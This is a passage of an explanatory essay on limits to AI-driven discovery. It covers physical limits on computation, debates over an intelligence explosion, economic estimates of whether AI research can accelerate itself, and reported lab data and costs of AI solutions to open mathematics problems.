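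In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions for past weather until its forecasts matched the later record as closely as possible. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days. Forecasters couldn't use the method in real time because it requires knowing the later weather. But if Lorenz was right, no starting conditions should have produced such accurate forecasts for so long.

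However, the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters instead of the starting conditions. This reduced its ten-day loss by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they adjusted the starting conditions. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because some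 of it may be overfitting, in which a model fits one stretch of weather without capturing how weather works.

AI models are also poorly suited to testing Lorenz's claim. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports that four recent models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, the process supposed to set the limit. Vonich and Hakim had suggested that this growth may hardly affect large weather systems, in which case the failure to reproduce it matters little. The experiments so far can't show which view is right. Two weeks remains the best-supported estimate of the limit, though it may be a few days or even weeks too short.

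Even if there were a firm limit on forecasting a system, scientists could still learn much about how it works. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but climatologists know that July will be warmer than January and can explain why.

### Energy, matter and light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information costs energy. The minimum for one bit at temperature T is:

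energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. Takahashi cites a 2017 estimate that a computer uses about 10^−17 joules each time it switches a bit, roughly 3,500 times the minimum. Twelve doublings of efficiency would close that gap, so this limit is fairly near for ordinary chips. Whole calculations waste more energy than single switches, mainly in moving data, which leaves more room for improvement. Reversible computers, which never erase information, could in principle use less than the minimum, but nobody knows when they will be practical.

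Landauer's limit does not rule out human-level machines. The brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second on ten watts, by Takahashi's figures, and no physical law prevents a cheap device from doing the same.

Energy also limits speed. As *Molecular Electronics* explains, a computer can't finish an operation faster than a quantum system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and that takes longer when the system has less energy. The maximum number of operations a second is 2E/πħ, where E is the energy and ħ is Planck's reduced constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, counting all its mass as energy available for computing. It could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits, and its temperature would be about a billion degrees.

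For comparison, a very large AI data centre in 2026 might contain a million chips, each performing 10^16 simple calculations a second. If each calculation is generously counted as 10,000 single-bit operations, the data centre performs 10^26 operations a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about 5 × 10^24 times as fast.

Other limits are tighter. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates that gravity lowers Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand if the computer performs many operations at once, and a billion if it performs them one at a time. A more realistic machine that stored its bits in atomic nuclei could reach about 10^39 operations a second, still ten trillion times as many as the data centre.

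If the data centre's speed doubled every two years, it would match that of the computer made of nuclei in about 86 years and reach Lloyd's bound in about 165. Computing could therefore keep growing exponentially for centuries only if it used far more matter.

The speed of light also limits large computers, because signals take longer to cross them. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could flip billions of times before a signal crossed the machine, so it would have to do most of its work in parallel. A computer spread around the Earth would need at least 67 milliseconds to send a signal to the opposite side, not much less than the 100 milliseconds a brain takes to respond. It could do a vast amount of local work in that time, but couldn't combine the results any sooner.

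### Walsh and Yampolskiy

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, combined limits of this kind with arguments about self-improvement. He expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had argued along similar lines, but in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he replied to all six of Walsh's arguments.

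| Subject | Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. | Nobody has tried teaching a dog for thousands of years. |
| The human level | Human intelligence is one point on a long scale, with no special claim to be a tipping point. | People can in principle carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, so their level may be special. |
| Self-improvement | Being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. | A machine better than people at everything would be better at AI research too. |
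| Diminishing returns | If each gain is half the last, intelligence never more than doubles. | Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. |
| Physical and other limits | Intelligence must have limits, and they need not be far above ours. | They may be too far away to matter. |
| Complexity | Faster machines can't decide undecidable problems or keep up with the hardest searches. | A superintelligence doesn't have to, because plenty of solvable problems remain. |

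*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) called Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". Some of the replies are also far from conclusive. On diminishing returns, Yampolskiy gave the example of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, as it did when applied to generation times. But a machine whose gains shrank in this way would need more than 272 million steps to become twenty times as intelligent as it was at the start. Gains that small would not produce an explosion unless the steps also became extremely short.

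Yampolskiy is right that a machine can be far more intelligent than people without solving unsolvable problems. But he is mistaken in suggesting that quantum computers would avoid most of the problems posed by computational complexity, since they speed up brute-force search only modestly and can't decide the halting problem.

Both men considered self-improvement the strongest objection or one of the strongest. Walsh observed that deep learning had become good at recognising speech but had not improved its own algorithms, which people still had to design. That was fair in 2016, but AI systems now do part of this design work. How much this speeds up progress has to be measured and can't be derived from mathematics or physics.

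### Whether intelligence has a maximum

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter imagined a simulated world full of intelligent software. If its computers became a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants and their surroundings would speed up together, so the inhabitants would notice only that the world outside had slowed down. To people outside, the thinking would be too fast to follow but otherwise the same, so there would be a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion.

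If the inhabitants sped up but their world did not, they would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But they would also wait longer, by their own clocks, for new information, and Hutter suspected that thinking more about the same facts eventually stops helping. Kelly's complaint about thinking without experiments is a more concrete version of this argument.

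To ask whether intelligence itself has an upper limit, Hutter needed a definition. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected performance in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments, which have a smaller K, count for more. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, for reasons related to the halting problem, but programs can approximate it.

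On this definition, intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can play better than a player who never loses, however fast their computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer can find it by searching to the end of every game, so programs can keep getting closer to it.

The existence of a maximum shows little about how much room for improvement remains. Hutter thought it unlikely that people were already near the top, though he couldn't rule it out. A tiny difference in score might have large consequences, as when a fraction of a second decides a race. The definition gives environments nobody will ever meet the same weight as real ones of equal simplicity, so an agent's score would not necessarily show how much it could discover in physics or medicine.

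Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. Chan and colleagues project almost exactly such an explosion, because their software loop needs no new chips. Hutter gave little argument for his view, and the dispute depends on how much more efficient algorithms can become, which his theory doesn't specify.

### What remains of "unlimited"

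Taken literally, the claim that enough computing power, speed and data would make discovery unlimited is false. No amount of them can produce a program that determines, for every program, whether it will halt, and an unstructured search through every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices would exhaust the universe's computing capacity. A finite amount of matter can also store only a finite number of discoveries. For Lloyd's one-litre computer, though, that number is too large to be much of a restriction, since its 10^31 bits could hold about 200 billion trillion books of a million words each.

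These limits do not prevent AI from doing a century of research in a decade or becoming far more intelligent than people. But the fact that physics allows much more computing does not show that either will happen, because the benefit of more compute depends on the problem. In a field where results rise in proportion to compute, ten trillion times the compute of a 2026 data centre would produce ten trillion times as many results. In a brute-force search, where each additional two-way choice doubles the work, the same increase would allow the search to cover 43 more choices.

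## Can AI research accelerate itself?

The laws of physics would allow AI systems far more capable than today's, but how quickly anyone could build them depends largely on the feedback loop between AI and AI research. If this loop is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating even without adding people or chips. Much of the disagreement about the singularity is about how strong the loop is, which economists have begun to estimate from data.

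### The core loop

The clearest account comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their loop has three links. A more capable AI system raises research effort, the combined contribution of people, AI systems and experiments. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. Higher efficiency then produces a more capable AI system from the same training compute. Each link has a strength, and multiplying them gives the strength of the loop:

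strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

With people and chips held constant, growth accelerates if the product is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, as with the return to research in the simpler model. So if a company speeds up by hiring staff and buying chips, that does not show that the loop can sustain itself.

To quantify the links, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and is maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

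They put the return to research at about 1 because, by one 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while the number of researchers and chips also roughly tripled. For the last link, they compared models' scores with their training compute and found an elasticity of 6.5, which means that doubling either compute or efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

Gaining one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). With a return of 1, that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. Without new people or chips, the extra effort has to come from the previous one-point improvement. Acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each point raises research productivity by at least about 15 per cent.

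Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of the actual gain, so they made a rough comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength needed to reach the threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

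On the same figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points a year, while the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute adds another nine or ten. A loop with a fixed stock of chips would lose the gains from compute, so it would start at less than half the recent pace and would have to speed up considerably to match it.

### How firm the threshold is

The calibration depends on several assumptions:

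- Better algorithms and more training compute have the same effect on capability.
- People, AI systems and experiments add up to a single quantity of research effort, which has grown at a steady rate.
- Companies spend their money where it helps most, so an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes. Running AI researchers still took a small share when efficiency was growing at the estimated rate.
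- The strength of each link stays the same over the range of models compared.
- The fourfold gain is real, and AI gave researchers no advantage in February 2025.

The last assumption is probably wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it refers to Claude Mythos Preview, while they counted the points using a different model. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, and a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 per cent per point. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked faster.

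Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs experiments. These errors all make the loop look stronger than it was, which supports the conclusion that it was below the threshold.

The threshold could be too high or too low. The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and uses a range of published estimates for the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

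| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

The bottom row uses an estimate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026, which covers improvements at every stage of building a model. If that estimate is right, a 9 per cent gain per point would be enough. The answer therefore depends on a quantity for which recent estimates differ enormously, partly because companies no longer reveal how much compute they use to train models.

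Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over past models may understate the current gain. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with people's and found that its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth shows that the company expected the models to be useful, but it does not measure what they produced.

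### Labour and experimental compute

AI systems doing research would still need chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace staff with computing, it should move much of its spending to computing when computing gets cheaper.

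Whitfill and Wu's first model counts the raw amount of compute. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other.

The second model counts the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share on computing, as they would if they could not replace it with labor. The model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

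The next table shows how research effort changes if labour grows and compute stays the same, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. Growth could then keep accelerating only if it would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

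The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, an incorrect figure would matter little, but if it changed much over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

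There is still a good argument for the second model, since an algorithm that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one. If AI systems became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, they could get more out of the same chips, but the second model assumes this will not happen.

### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and projected the results to larger scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose value depends on scale, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would help models of any size.

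Better algorithms may not be able to replace training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals compute multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more compute.

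Gundlach's result shows that past gains from better algorithms depended on growing compute, but future gains may depend on it less. Companies expected to train much larger models, so they had good reason to develop algorithms for them, which may partly explain the past pattern. An AI system working with a fixed number of chips could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

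### Chips, software and the economy

AI can also improve the supply of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, analyzes networks of technologies that improve one another. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration may sustain it together.

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up further software improvement by 0.8 per cent and chip improvement by 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up further chip improvement by 0.8 per cent and software improvement by 0.3 per cent. Neither technology could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both become 1 per cent better, each improves 1.1 per cent faster, so growth accelerates. In larger networks of technologies, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures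 how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement, is above 1.

More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to improve it further. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the software loop had a strength of about 0.56, so these economic loops would need to supply the other 0.44 to reach a total of 1. If the money went only on training compute, each one-point gain on Epoch's index would have to raise the training compute budget by about 7 per cent.

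AI companies' revenue has been tripling each year, which suggests a gain of this size is possible, but investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. The wider economy shows much less effect. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. Economic loops also depend on construction, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

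### Efficiency and capability

In most models of the loop, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks and tracks both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks.

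In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI's capability and its efficiency both improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do slow overall progress. If efficiency lags, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same chips across them, so the supply of AI labour does not grow.

Tadepalli estimated capability growth from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in its tests. He calculated that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do. If people had to do 50 of every 100 hours of work, they would have to do 20 after one doubling and 8 after two. Counting only the growth in time horizons that came from better software, he found a return on capability of 3.45, well above the required 1.

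The return on efficiency is only 1.07. The compute needed for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research labour has grown about 2.4-fold. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose where data were poor.

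Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced self-sustaining acceleration, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its result is too favourable to acceleration if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. It also leaves out AI systems that choose research directions better than any person, and this second omission could make the result too pessimistic.

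Tadepalli's results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, even though one study puts the loop near the threshold and the other well below it. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI has helped so far, while Tadepalli estimated what would eventually happen if recent trends continued and AI took over nearly all research tasks.

### Data and narrow progress

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain, so better training data counts as better algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of this measured progress comes from better data, including better-filtered internet text and expensive new material for later stages of training.

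If Millidge is right, some of the measured return to research came from data, an input that a feedback loop with fixed resources might lack. Companies can probably gain only once from better data filtering. They have also spent large sums on data for the later stages of training, often paying people to write problems or check answers. AI systems could produce more of this material in subjects where answers can be checked automatically. Ho and colleagues are more optimistic than Millidge because they think most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the bottleneck is.

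The loop could also accelerate without making AI much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities, so an AI system might become excellent at speeding up programs but remain poor at running a clinical trial.

Even narrow acceleration may stop after a spurt. If a calculation already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law also limits the overall gain: as AI speeds up some steps, the steps it does not improve take up a growing share of the total time. In one of METR's experiments, agents quickly found easy ways to speed up the training of a small model, but extra spending soon stopped helping.

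In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI tested whether AI can find a major new method on its own. They gave agents the problem that a recent paper, which the models had never seen, had addressed. The paper introduced a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The best agents achieved 15 per cent of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test covered only one technique, and few researchers would have discovered it on request either. Still, the result suggests that in October 2026 AI was much better at improving known methods than at inventing new ones.

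### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" still means working under human supervision. To calculate these figures, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

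If Claude did that 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with the remaining work, or smaller if experiments were slow.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work. That month, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. If AI were rapidly getting better at research, success on such tasks should have been rising.

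OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a later report from November, shows the estimated success rate of agents working alone rising from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

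This weakens Naam's objection but does not fully answer it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rise may come from changes in the tasks researchers gave to agents. If researchers learned to choose tasks that suited the agents, the success rate would rise without the agents improving. And although a higher success rate shows that AI is doing more work, it does not show that models are improving faster.

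Staff interviews also suggest that people still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

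OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The questions were hypothetical, but researchers had to weigh the agents against staff or compute, so their answers may be more realistic than direct estimates of productivity.

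### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took 11 weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

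Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If training compute kept adding points at the old rate, METR's figure implies that algorithms were adding about three times as many points as before. This estimate uses the calibration's split between compute and algorithms.

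The acceleration is harder to see in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He argued that scores from unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot test those models, so METR's access is valuable, but everyone else has to rely on its account.

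Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He summarized METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further.

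At least part of the acceleration has two other possible explanations. One is a new method. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People could have produced such a change without help from AI. But reasoning models appeared in 2024, so their arrival alone does not explain a change of pace in October 2025.

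The other is experimental compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argued that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. He used a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46 per cent faster, while doubling both doubles its speed. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli put the share below half once the extra compute is counted separately. He is right to separate it when assessing whether acceleration can sustain itself, because those chips come from outside the software loop.

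In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff gave METR a much higher estimate of their own productivity. Those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. When reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) had given little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

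Even a twelvefold gain may be too small for a self-sustaining loop. If Anthropic's models improved by 15 points a year on Epoch's index until October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast afterwards, they would have improved by about 38 points between February 2025 and October 2026. A twelvefold gain over 38 points is less than 7 per cent per point, which is below the 9 per cent in the original calibration and less than half the threshold. AI research at Anthropic could therefore have become much faster and still need more chips and people to keep accelerating.

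### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful missing number is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in the leading companies' own models. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Each year, companies could publish how much compute they need to train a model that reaches a fixed score, and how much they need to run it. They would have to do this for models of several sizes to show how much of the improvement depends on scale.

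Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could answer without revealing how their algorithms work. The spending figures would help settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli, because they would show how much experimental compute grew as researchers became more productive.

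Measuring how a model's capability affects research requires an experiment. A company could randomly assign teams to two models five points apart on Epoch's index and give each team the same number of chips. Teams with the better model should get about twice as much research done at the 15 per cent threshold, and about one and a half times as much at 9 per cent. Independent judges could compare the efficiency gains that the teams found, so that the result wouldn't depend on the researchers' impressions of their own speed.

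A second experiment could vary labour and compute separately. Doubling the staff would be expensive and reveal little, since the result would be almost the same whether the elasticity was 1 or 2.58. But a company could give one team a hundred times as many AI researchers as another, with the same experimental compute. The expected gain would range from nothing to 35-fold, depending on the elasticity. The AI researchers would have to be good enough to do the whole job, or the result might reflect only their weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting with a cheaper step, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

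The most direct test would be to keep a team's staff and chips fixed but let it use each new AI system it built. If the efficiency of the team's algorithms grew by a larger percentage each quarter, software progress would be accelerating itself, at least for a time. If the percentage gains shrank, the acceleration at leading companies would probably depend on the people and chips they keep adding.

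## What AI systems have discovered, and at what cost

If discovery is limited mainly by resources, more spending should keep producing discoveries in every field, not only in AI research, where companies can track their progress with benchmark scores. Mathematics has the best records for testing this, because a computer can check a finished proof and some groups have published what their proofs cost.

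### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that remain unsolved. AI companies have announced solutions to some of them, but they rarely report how many problems they tried or how much they spent. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that records both. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. An AI system gets one attempt at each, without human help or internet access, and must stop after $300 or 72 hours. It has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

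Only one of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved any problems. It disproved a conjecture about graphs for $218 and proved one about prime factors for $247. With a budget of $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3 per cent, a solution costs about $10,000.

That figure needs correcting because Epoch AI, which ran the test, priced Astra's attempts at a cheaper model's rates, as OpenAI had not yet published Astra's own. Each failed attempt cost $545 to $572. The extra money also produced a third solution, for $405, which Epoch left out of the score.

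Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five solutions.

| What is counted | Spending | Solutions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score, at the intended budget | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| The same run, at Astra's actual prices | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
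| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

Taken at face value, the table shows steeply diminishing returns. From the top row to the bottom, spending rises 11-fold while the number of solutions rises 2.5-fold, an elasticity of about 0.38. Starting from the middle row instead gives about 0.29. At these elasticities, ten times as many solutions would cost between 400 and 3,000 times as much.

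The rows are not strictly comparable because Epoch changed the budget and the agent's setup together, tried some problems more often than others, and kept paying for new attempts at problems Astra had already solved. Measuring how returns change with budget would require running the same agent on the same problems and changing only the budget.

The individual attempts suggest that most problems were either within Astra's reach or well beyond it. Astra solved two problems in all ten attempts at them, and three others in four attempts out of ten. On 56 more, it failed in all 172 attempts. If each of those attempts had had even a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only 3 per cent. The successful attempts together cost less than $5,000 of the $220,000, so nearly all the money went on failed attempts.

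The same point explains a much lower figure from OpenAI. In August 2026 the company announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. That is $200 a problem, close to what Astra's two official successes cost Epoch. The gap between $200 and $10,000 is mostly the cost of failed attempts, which OpenAI's figure leaves out if Astra also tried problems it couldn't solve.

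Using a newer model helped more than making extra attempts with the old one. By 29 October, Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a batch of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch gives no cost for those proofs, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more on each problem.

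The test probably understates what the models can do in mathematics, because a correct argument can take a lot of work to write in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### Navier–Stokes and what followed

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a vortex that tightens and spins faster until its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

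OpenAI had put an unreleased model to work on all six remaining problems a week earlier. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours, using 130 billion tokens and costing "millions of dollars". International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* gives a total of about 300 billion tokens for all the problems the agents tried, so more than half were used on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Few mathematics departments could afford this, but 130 billion tokens is little more than 1 per cent of what OpenAI can generate in a day, according to the capacity estimate that Chan and colleagues used.

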